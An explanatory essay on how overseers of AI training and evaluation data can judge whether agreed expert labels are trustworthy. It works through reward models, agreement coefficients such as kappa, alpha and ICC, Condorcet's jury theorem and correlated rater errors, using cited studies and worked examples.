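# When overseers should reject the agreed judgments of expert human raters

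## Expert raters, their labels and the overseer's choice

Companies that build AI models pay doctors, mathematicians, engineers and other professionals to judge what the models write. These expert raters categorize answers, score them, compare them in pairs or write the answer a model should have given. Each judgment they record is a label, which developers use to train and test models. Overseers, the people or teams who decide which labels to use, often know less about the subject than the raters do, and they usually accept a label as correct when several raters agree on it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. Most of the managers among them aimed for high agreement. Several conceded that agreement does not make a label correct, but outsiders expected to see agreement.

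*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots in late 2024. When a parent asked what to do about a constipated child, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recommended fluids, such as water or a little diluted prune juice. The physician who reviewed the answer objected that infants under six months should not have water, which can kill them. The study defined an answer as "unsafe" if any element of it could harm a patient who acted on it, so it did not matter that most constipated children are older than that.

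Only one physician read each answer in that study. Suppose a developer sends the same answer to three doctors, and all three happen to think of a one-year-old and mark it safe. An overseer looking at the three marks would see nothing wrong.

### From the label to a reward

Much expert judgment enters training as preference comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question and records which is better, and often by how much. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method is used because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The three doctors, for example, might prefer the advice about water to a vaguer answer that tells the parent to call a paediatrician.

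*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes some 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia collected and published. Raters of science questions needed a degree in a relevant subject, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale from "the first is much better" to "the second is much better", and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The team threw out every pair that any rater had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it kept the three closest scores, dropped the pair if those scores were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result.

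The developer then uses the results to train a second AI model, the reward model, which scores answers to questions. Training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. The reward model scores many answers that no doctor will read, and if its training comparisons favoured brisk advice over a question about the child's age, it will probably favour brisk advice elsewhere. Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily to the final model. He also points out that the preferred answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and that both may be wrong. Training still pushes the chatbot towards the preferred answer.

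A reward can also come from a rubric, a list of criteria for one question, such as "asks how old the child is", each worth points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) write in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that the reward is usually the sum of the points for the criteria an answer meets. Experts don't have to write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model derives 7 to 20 of them for each medical or scientific question from a reference answer, which the dataset treats as correct, and the rubric is then used directly as the training reward. One mistake in a reference answer can therefore affect several criteria.

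### From the label to a benchmark score

The three doctors might instead be helping to build a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. In the simplest design, each question has a reference answer and a model earns a point for matching it. Medical advice needs more detailed scoring, because a good plan has many parts that differ in importance.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) takes 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A rating of 7 or more means a good plan includes the action, and a rating of 3 or less means a good plan leaves it out. Going against a rating is a more serious mistake the further the rating is from the middle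 of the scale. A language model then reads the plan being tested and matches its recommendations to the rated actions, and the score is calculated from the model's judgments.

If all three physicians gave "offer the baby water" an 8 on such a list, these rules would charge a model that left the advice out with a moderately harmful omission and give credit to a model that included it. The more careful model would lose points every time anyone ran the benchmark. Wu and colleagues found that their automatic grader agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another. But this check only tested how well the grader matched plans to the list, so the result would be just as good if a rating on the list were wrong.

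### How several raters come to one judgment

Agreement among three doctors can mean different things. In the NOHARM ratings, the physicians worked separately, so any matching scores were reached independently. Wu and colleagues required unanimity only for the most severe grade of harm. If only one or two physicians rated an error as severe, it counted as one grade milder. They chose this rule because judgments of severe harm vary a good deal between doctors. The rule prevents one alarmist from setting the grade, but it also overrules a physician who alone has spotted a real danger.

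Majority vote overrules that physician more often. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and describes majority vote as standard practice. If two doctors mark the water answer safe and one marks it unsafe, the label is "safe", and it does not record the objection of the only doctor who thought of a newborn. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, used majority vote even with experts paid $250 an hour. It labelled each preference comparison with the majority verdict of three raters and dropped the items on which all three differed or most saw no difference.

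Averaging preserves some of a rater's dissent but can produce a verdict that no rater gave. Suppose two of Nvidia's raters find the first answer slightly better and one finds the second slightly better. A majority vote would favor the first answer. The average rounds to zero, a tie, which was not an option on the raters' scale. Wang and colleagues published pairs whose average rounded to zero but left them out of the reward model's training.

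Raters can also talk until they agree. Discussion brings out context that a label alone omits, and Munir and colleagues report that it can make labels more accurate. But three raters who agree after discussion no longer provide three separate opinions. The doctor who thought of newborns may have persuaded the other two, or a senior colleague may have changed that doctor's mind, and the final label would be unanimous either way.

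In the last arrangement, one expert writes an answer and others approve it, sometimes after a substantive review. Every specialist assigned to a NOHARM case had to approve the case and its recommendations independently before the case was included, and in 61% of cases this review led to small changes in the recommendations or to extra case details. In other projects, approvers may check little. Munir and colleagues found that people checking a machine's plausible suggestion are more inclined to confirm it than to do the harder work of disagreeing. A colleague's well-written answer probably has a similar effect.

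An overseer who did not run the labelling may be unable to tell which of these happened. Harvey and colleagues note that many papers do not describe their labelling process.

### Random error and shared error

Suppose each doctor, through tiredness or haste, overlooks the danger to young infants in one answer out of ten, independently of the others. All three will overlook it in about one answer in a thousand, and at least two will in about 28 in a thousand. With five doctors, a majority would miss it in fewer than nine in a thousand. Adding raters is a good way to reduce the effect of random errors like these.

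Now suppose that the doctors never tire, but their instruction sheet tells them all to assume that a child is over the age of one. They will all make the same mistake about a younger child, and adding more doctors will only make it look better supported. According to Harvey and colleagues, raters can share an error because they misread the concept they are supposed to judge, start from the same false assumption, or interpret a vague instruction in the same wrong way. Their ratings may then have high reliability, because repeating the exercise gives the same result, but low validity, because the result does not measure what the overseer wanted to know.

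*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate labelling errors by source. Some errors vary within one person, who might mark a true claim about Venus as false on one occasion and true on another. Others are consistent within a person, as when a rater who lacks medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time. Still others come from the item itself, which misleads whoever reads it. Averaging labels across raters reduces the occasional errors. It also reduces the consistent personal errors if the raters err in different directions, which they may not if they all trained in the same hospital. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the item causes in everyone, however many raters there are.

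That last component is hard to measure. Chew and colleagues fitted their model to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. But "wrong" here meant different from the consensus label, so a pair on which all four people made the same mistake would have counted as free of error. Finding such a mistake requires information other than the raters' agreement.

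### What the overseer can do with an agreed label

Data teams already reject many labels when raters disagree. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, three doctoral students in computer science labelled each comparison independently, and the team discarded 15% of instances because the preferences conflicted. Nvidia's team and *Multimodal RewardBench* dropped items on similar grounds. All of these filters remove items because raters disagree, so a comparison on which every rater made the same mistake passes as full agreement.

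The filters don't determine how to treat an agreed label, so the overseer has to decide. The simplest option is to use the label as it stands. This is presumably right for most agreed labels, and an overseer who second-guessed every one would have little reason to hire experts.

The overseer can also withhold the label, keeping it out of training and evaluation without replacing it. An overseer can do this without knowing the right answer. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tree labelled as a strawberry, where anyone can see the mistake without knowing the species of the tree. In the case of the constipated child, an overseer with no medical training might notice that the parent never stated the child's age and that the doctors' comments assume different ages. That is reason enough to withhold the label, even if the overseer has no view on whether babies may drink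 water. The money spent on the label is lost, though Lambert treats waste on this scale as normal and thinks millions of dollars' worth of preference data probably never reaches a final model. A less visible problem arises if the withheld items are mostly the difficult ones, because the remaining benchmark is then easier than the work it represents.

A further check delays the decision and helps only if it suits the suspected fault. A fourth doctor from the same hospital may catch a lapse but will probably repeat a shared assumption. If the raters ignored their instructions, Harvey and colleagues suggest retraining them. Vague instructions need rewriting, and an item that lacks needed information should be repaired or removed. Sometimes the overseer can look instead for outcome data, later events or independent sources that show whether the judgment was right, without asking more raters.

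The remaining option is to reverse the label, here by recording the answer as unsafe. This requires good evidence that the new label is right. That requirement is easy to miss when there are only two possible labels, because disproving "safe" would prove "unsafe". Often, however, the overseer has shown only that the doctors had poor grounds for their verdict, which can still be true. Rejecting other kinds of label leaves even more possibilities. If the first of two answers is not better than the second, the second may be better or the two may be equally good, and in either case both may be dangerous. On a nine-point scale, ruling out one rating leaves eight. A reversed label also looks like any other in the data, so if the overseer is wrong, the model learns the overseer's mistake instead of the experts'. How much evidence each option needs depends on what the overseer can check.

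Three defects can give an overseer reason to doubt a unanimous label. The raters may agree on judgments that cannot all be correct, such as that water is safe for every baby and that it is dangerous for a four-month-old. Their verdict may not fit their reasons, as when three doctors mark an answer safe but each adds that it gives dangerous advice for a newborn. Or they may share a bias, where a common cause leads them to err in the same direction, as might happen with three doctors who have only treated older children.

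## What agreement statistics measure and what they miss

An overseer can't read every one of thousands of labels, so the data team usually reports agreement as a single number. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters chose the same label. Raw agreement makes raters look more reliable than they are, because some matches happen by chance. Two doctors who flipped coins to mark answers safe or unsafe would agree on about half of them.

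### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort the same items into categories. It has the form that most agreement coefficients share, as Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) explain in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

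Suppose two doctors mark the same 100 chatbot answers:

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: safe** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Doctor A: unsafe** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Doctors A and B agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 answers, so Pₒ is 0.80. Doctor A marks 60% of the answers safe and Doctor B marks 50% safe. If their choices were independent, both would choose "safe" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of answers and "unsafe" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Pₑ is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

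Kappa corrects for Pₑ, the agreement expected by chance. Pₑ depends only on how often each rater uses each label, whether or not the raters are guessing, so kappa changes with the mix of items. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) gives an example in which two researchers choosing studies for a review agree 80% of the time, but their kappa is only 0.375 because they included most of the studies they looked at, which raises Pₑ.

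### When one label is rare

Safety data is often lopsided in this way, since most answers are acceptable. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues collected 2,000 medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted online and had general practitioners answer them. Two other doctors then judged each answer independently, approving it as correct and complete or rejecting it. The last column below gives the counts expected if the two doctors' verdicts were unrelated.

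| Verdicts | Answers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 1,804 | 1,805 |
| One approves, one rejects | 192 | 190 |
| Both reject | 4 | 5 |

The doctors agreed on 90.4% of the answers, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa is −0.011. Chance agreement is this high because 95% of all their verdicts were approvals. If each had approved answers at random at that rate, both would have approved 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of answers and both would have rejected 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

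Ahmed and colleagues call kappa uninformative for data this skewed, and the problem is familiar. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for scores that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

In the Bangladeshi data, though, kappa is quite informative. When one doctor rejected an answer, the other also rejected it in only 4% of cases, about the rate at which doctors rejected answers in general. The team kept only the answers that both doctors approved, discarding 196. If a third doctor behaved like the first two, that doctor would reject about 5% of the remaining answers, the same rate as before the filter, so by this measure the filter did not improve the set.

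The answers may still be good. Doctors wrote them, and perhaps nearly all were fine and the rejections were mistakes or matters of taste. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Kraemer and colleagues defended kappa on similar grounds, arguing that raters rarely achieve high reliability on items that are all much alike. Kappa measures how well raters tell items apart, and these answers may have differed little. To find out whether the doctors could spot a dangerous answer, an overseer would have to include some without telling them.

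Ahmed and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. For these data, its estimate is 9.5% instead of 90.5%, which gives an AC1 of 0.894. This high value offers little reassurance that the doctors agreed on which answers to reject, because AC1 would still have been 0.89 if they had rejected just as many answers but never the same one.

Kljajic and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated labels for seizures in the brain recordings of newborns. Once the common label outnumbered the rare one by more than about ten to one, AC1 stayed above 0.9 even when one set of labels missed every seizure, while kappa fell to zero. Kappa can still be high when a label is rare. In one set of real recordings, samples without a seizure outnumbered those with one by about 50 to 1, yet three experts reached 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more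 than two raters. Unlike the doctors in Bangladesh, who disagreed about which answers were bad, these experts were finding the same seizures.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. On a numerical scale, disagreement usually means the squared difference between two scores. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits large projects where no rater labels every item.

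A negative alpha can mean only that one rater is stricter than another, not that they hold opposite views. Suppose one doctor scores every answer 4 and another scores every answer 2. They never rank two answers in opposite orders, but they differ by two points on every item. Two scores drawn at random from the pool come from the same doctor about half the time, and then they match. Observed disagreement is therefore about twice the expected disagreement, so alpha is close to −1, the same as if the doctors held opposite views. *Exposía* (2026), which deals with the grading of academic writing, traces one of its own negative alphas to a similar shift in scores between two groups of raters, and others to rare labels.

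The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is also for numerical scores. In the form used here, it is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Rater variance arises because some people are stricter than others, and leftover variance covers everything else, such as lapses and personal reactions to particular items. The ICC is higher for an average of several raters than for a single rater, because some of their quirks cancel out. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k similar raters has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). For example, the average of three raters with a reliability of 0.56 each has a reliability of 0.79.

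### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

These coefficients all compare raters with one another, so they measure reliability. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that an overseer needs other evidence to assess validity.

Narayanan used SummEval, a public dataset of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both panels were reliable. For coherence, the reliability of the average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Narayanan then had a language model score the same summaries. Developers often use such automatic judges in place of people, and check them by correlating their scores with human ones. Across the four qualities, this judge's correlation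 with the experts ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, while its correlation with the crowdworkers ranged from 0.03 to 0.07. The choice of panel would therefore have determined whether a developer considered the judge well validated or rejected it.

Noise in the crowdworkers' scores can't explain this. Their average score had a reliability of 0.83, so it could correlate as highly as 0.91 with a perfect measure of whatever they were rating. A weak judge can't explain it either, because the experts' own scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did.

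The two panels seem to have measured different things. Differences between systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', roughly what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on the news article, so they were responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, perhaps how interesting the story was. People use SummEval to compare systems, and the crowdworkers' labels were nearly worthless for that purpose, but their reliability did not show this.

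Narayanan claims that the panels are not interchangeable, but does not claim that the experts were right. The panels also worked under different rules. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated once, and their alpha of 0.49 was higher than the experts' first-round alpha, so an overseer choosing a panel by alpha at that point would have chosen the crowdworkers.

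Low reliability can also make a model look better than the experts. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied expert ratings of mathematics lessons in American primary schools. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and met regularly to keep their standards aligned. Even so, the correlation between two raters' scores ranged from only 0.19 to 0.47 across the 13 aspects of teaching they rated. Hardy trained models on lesson transcripts and these scores. On every aspect, the models agreed with a human rater better than another human did, which made them "super-human" by the usual measures.

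Closer analysis revealed problems that the correlations did not show. On the quality of teachers' explanations, lasting differences between teachers accounted for about 15% of the variation in the human scores and none of the variation in the models'. Hardy suggests that the models had learned speech patterns that accompany high scores but have little to do with explaining well. A statistical model that separated each rater's severity from the quality of the lesson also showed racial bias among both the human raters and the models. On one aspect, where fewer than 1% of the training labels were the top score, every model Hardy trained was biased against Black teachers.

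Hardy's data include a measure of how much each teacher's pupils learned, which few labelling projects have. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate some of these lessons and compared the results with both the experts' ratings and the pupils' progress. Models that matched the experts more closely did not match the learning gains more closely, and in many cases they matched them less well. The study shows that agreement with expert ratings is a poor guide to whether a model can recognise teaching that works. It doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because learning gains are noisy and the study tested models, not experts. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that data teams in education should stop using agreement to decide which labels to accept and give priority to whether the labels help pupils learn.

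### Averages that no rater holds

Sometimes the overseer receives one label although the experts never agreed on it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together on the scoring guide for 90 minutes. Then each of them independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. These were some of the results:

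| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Under the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues use, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent, and data with an alpha below 0.67 should not support any conclusion. Every single-rater ICC was poor. Four alphas were negative. Three were too close to zero to mean much, but the alpha for boundaries (how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do) was clearly negative.

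Disagreement also varied with the subject. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points on responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 on self-harm and 0.46 on attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the area of greatest disagreement, although their figure for responses that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher than the one for suicide.

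They interpret the negative alpha for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. That is probably wrong, because the ICC for the same scores is positive, which it would not be if the psychiatrists generally ranked the responses in opposite orders. The scores look more like those of the two imaginary doctors who always gave 4 and 2. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

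In interviews, both experts could explain their scores. Expert C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A response that recommends seeing a doctor but never mentions being an AI would get a 4 from Expert A and a 2 from Expert C. The average is 3, a middling score that matches neither expert's judgment.

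Training a reward model on the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings would distort their views further. Expert C objected to almost every response and gave nearly all of them the same score, so C's ratings would hardly affect which responses the model learns to prefer. Those preferences would depend almost entirely on the other two psychiatrists' ratings.

Hiring more psychiatrists would not solve this. By the formula for averages, averaging the ratings of about 32 psychiatrists like these three would raise the ICC for boundaries to 0.75, and another 32 would produce much the same average. But if half the psychiatrists sided with Expert A and half with Expert C, the average would be an opinion that none of them held.

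### Whether to keep the disagreement

Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve such disagreement. They want experts to declare their clinical approach before scoring, and datasets to keep each score alongside the approach behind it. They doubt that discussion would help, because the psychiatrists had already trained together. Any agreement they reached through more discussion might only reflect willingness to conform, and on a question like boundaries, one of them would have to give up a defensible position.

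The opposing argument is that a safety decision needs one answer. A reply to a person in crisis either includes the reminder or leaves it out, and a filter either blocks a message or lets it through. A developer who stores three opinions still has to choose. Jafari and colleagues suggest favouring the experts whose approach suits the setting, such as a crisis line, but they concede that this does not work for a general chatbot, where the next user could be anyone. They also suggest that strong disagreement should trigger more cautious behaviour. That is already a rule for reaching one answer, and the psychiatrists may not agree on what counts as cautious. Expert B warned that a safe but cold reply could lead someone to close the chat and not try again.

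The disagreement may also be less deep than Jafari and colleagues believe. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Harvey and colleagues note that labelling projects rarely check this. Psychiatrists can also agree closely on a narrower question. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written guide to sort online posts into four levels of suicide risk. They never differed by more than one level, and their weighted kappas, which count small disagreements as less serious than large ones, were between 0.94 and 0.96. This check covered only 20 posts, and the other 496 labels in the dataset rest on one psychiatrist's judgment. Still, how much experts disagree depends on what they have to judge.

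The dispute about boundaries could be narrowed in the same way. Whether a reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help are questions of fact, and Experts A and C would presumably answer both the same way. The remaining dispute is over whether a reply *must* include the reminder, which is a policy the overseer can choose openly after hearing the psychiatrists' reasons. This gives the developer its one answer without pretending that the experts agreed. An overseer who receives only the average, a 3, can do none of this and has good reason to withhold the label until the separate scores arrive.

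### What each coefficient entitles an overseer to conclude

An overseer can conclude from a high kappa that two raters sort these items in much the same way, and not just because both favour one label. A kappa near zero means that one rater's labels do not help predict the other's. The raters may be careless, or the items may hardly differ. If one label is rare, the overseer should check how often both raters used it on the same item.

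Alpha supports the same kind of conclusion for larger panels and incomplete data. When it is low or negative, the overseer should compare the raters' average scores before deciding that they see the items differently, because some raters may only be stricter than others.

A single-rater ICC shows how well one person's score separates the items, and an ICC for an average shows how closely another panel of the same size would reproduce the result. Reporting only the ICC for the average can make weak agreement look respectable. Across all eight factors, the psychiatrists' ICC was 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for the average of three.

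Every agreement coefficient also depends on which items were rated. Jafari and colleagues found more disagreement about boundaries in responses from OpenAI's GPT-5 than in those from the other three models they tested, so a figure from one model's answers may not hold for the next model's. Narayanan points out that keeping only the closest scores, as Nvidia's team did, makes reliability look better than it was. Two doctors approved every answer in the published version of BanTMedQA, so raw agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

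No agreement coefficient can establish whether a particular label is right. Whether a panel's kappa is high or low, its unanimous label for a given answer may be right or wrong. To judge that label, the overseer needs to know how likely the raters were to make the same mistake.

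## When agreement among experts is evidence of truth

When five doctors mark the same answer safe, either it is safe or five trained people have all made the same mistake. Five identical mistakes seem unlikely, and that is the basic case for trusting an agreed label. It rests on four premises:

- Each rater is right more often than not about items of this kind.
- The raters' errors are independent, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
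- The raters are all answering the question that the overseer wants answered.
- The raters report what they think.

Raters can violate the premise about the question without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a presidential election, where voters may be choosing the candidate who best serves the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences, and the correct vote depends on which. The psychiatrists who scored chatbots' statements of their limits had a similar problem, but their disagreement revealed it. If five doctors are asked whether an answer is safe and all of them judge whether it is accurate, they may agree perfectly, but their agreement is then good evidence that the answer is accurate, not necessarily that it is safe.

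The premise about honest reporting fails if a company pays raters, or keeps them on, according to how often they match the majority. Raters then have a reason to submit the label they expect the others to choose, so they can all agree on a label that none of them believes.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out in 1785 what follows from the premises about accuracy and independence. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each rater has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. If their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right the more raters there are, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. (The theorem compares odd numbers of raters, to avoid ties.)

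Take five doctors who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

If five doctors independently label an answer safe or unsafe, and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability 10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵, or about 0.942. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which doctors are right. Unanimity is stronger evidence. All five are right with probability 0.328 and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so if safe and unsafe answers are equally common, a unanimous label is right 99.9% of the time.

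By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than the individual raters when they are usually wrong. If each doctor is right only 40% of the time when judging a certain kind of answer, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Adding raters can also reduce accuracy when they differ in skill. A doctor who is right 95% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. That panel of three is right about 82% of the time, because the two weaker doctors sometimes outvote the stronger one.

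Independence is the harder premise to satisfy, as the example of the doctors with the same faulty instruction sheet showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that raters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods, or even work in the same hot, noisy room. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that the members of many expert panels see the same evidence, which violates Condorcet's independence premise.

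One way to make independence more believable is to sort items by the influences that the raters share. For example, the doctors' remaining errors might be independent among parents' questions that omit the child's age, but the doctors may usually be wrong on those questions. The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between the two premises, because holding more shared influences fixed makes independence more believable but also makes it more likely that some of the resulting groups of items mislead nearly all the raters.

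Suppose nine-tenths of questions are ordinary and the rest are misleading. Each doctor is right on 90% of the ordinary questions but only 10% of the misleading ones, or 82% overall. A majority of five doctors is right on 99% of the ordinary questions but on less than 1% of the misleading ones, where it does worse than a single doctor. As the panel grows, its overall accuracy approaches but never exceeds 90%, the share of questions that are ordinary. An overseer who knows only that these doctors are right 82% of the time can't tell which of their unanimous labels are for misleading questions.

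### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Errors usually overlap in part. A formula from survey statistics converts a panel with overlapping errors into an equivalent number of independent raters. Score each rater 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and let r be the average correlation between two raters' scores. If each score has variance v, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. When the scores are correlated, the variance of the average is larger:

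(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of m independent scores would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five raters and r = 0.5, the effective number of raters is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Adding more raters can't raise it above 1/r, which here is 2.

This r is a correlation between errors. Two excellent doctors may choose the same label almost every time because both are right, even if their rare errors are unrelated. An overseer therefore needs a sample of items with known answers to calculate r.

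The effective number also doesn't determine how often a unanimous label is right, because errors with the same r can fall in different patterns. For example, five doctors who are each right 80% of the time might all repeat one handbook's opinion on half the items and judge the rest independently. If the handbook is also right 80% of the time, r is 0.5 and the majority is right 87% of the time. Most unanimous labels then come from the handbook, so they are right only 85% of the time, compared with 99.9% for independent doctors. When the doctors split, they must have judged independently, and the majority is right 91% of the time.

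Some of the clearest measurements of shared errors come from automatic judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine older language models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

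Judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, found a wider gap in a panel of 21 judges, with an average correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Even so, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

Kohli estimates that similar panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, and suggests that the problem is specific to language models. But the comparison is biased in people's favor, because the estimate uses ten labels per item drawn from the same pool of 100 people whose majority defines the right answer. Any mistake that most of them shared therefore counts as correct. These people were also not experts, so the figure is weak evidence of how independent the judgments of five doctors from one hospital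 would be.

### When unanimity is a warning

The doctors with the handbook were more trustworthy when one of them dissented. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in general in *Too good to be true*. They assume a small chance of a hidden failure that makes every observation come out the same way whatever the truth is. Each further agreeing observation makes an honest mistake less likely but can also make the failure more likely.

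Gunn and colleagues' best-known example is a police line-up, in which witnesses say whether they recognise the criminal among a suspect and several other people. Based on experiments with staged crimes, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time. In those experiments, 80% of witnesses picked somebody even when the criminal was absent, so with six people to choose from, an innocent suspect would be picked about 13% of the time. The hidden failure is a biased line-up, perhaps one where only the suspect fits the description. Every witness then has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not.

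If half of all suspects are guilty and 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls with each additional witness who agrees. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The model carries over to expert raters. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and each rater judges an answer correctly 80% of the time. For 2% of answers something goes wrong, such as an instruction that leads raters to approve nearly everything, and each rater then has a 95% chance of saying "good" regardless of quality. After n unanimous verdicts of "good", the probability that the answer is good is:

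(0.49 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.49 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.49 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.02 × 0.95ⁿ)

It may be easier to see with counts. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 suffer the failure, half of them good and half bad. The table shows how many answers would get a unanimous "good":

| Raters | Good, no failure | Bad, no failure | Good, failure | Bad, failure | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,007 | 8 | 81 | 81 | 96% |
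| 10 | 526 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 91% |
| 20 | 56 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 72% |

Confidence in a unanimous judgment peaks at four raters. Beyond that, there are hardly any honest mistakes left to remove, and unanimity becomes rare much faster among unbiased raters than among biased ones. Twenty raters who are each right 80% of the time should almost never all agree, so when they do, a shared bias is the more likely explanation.

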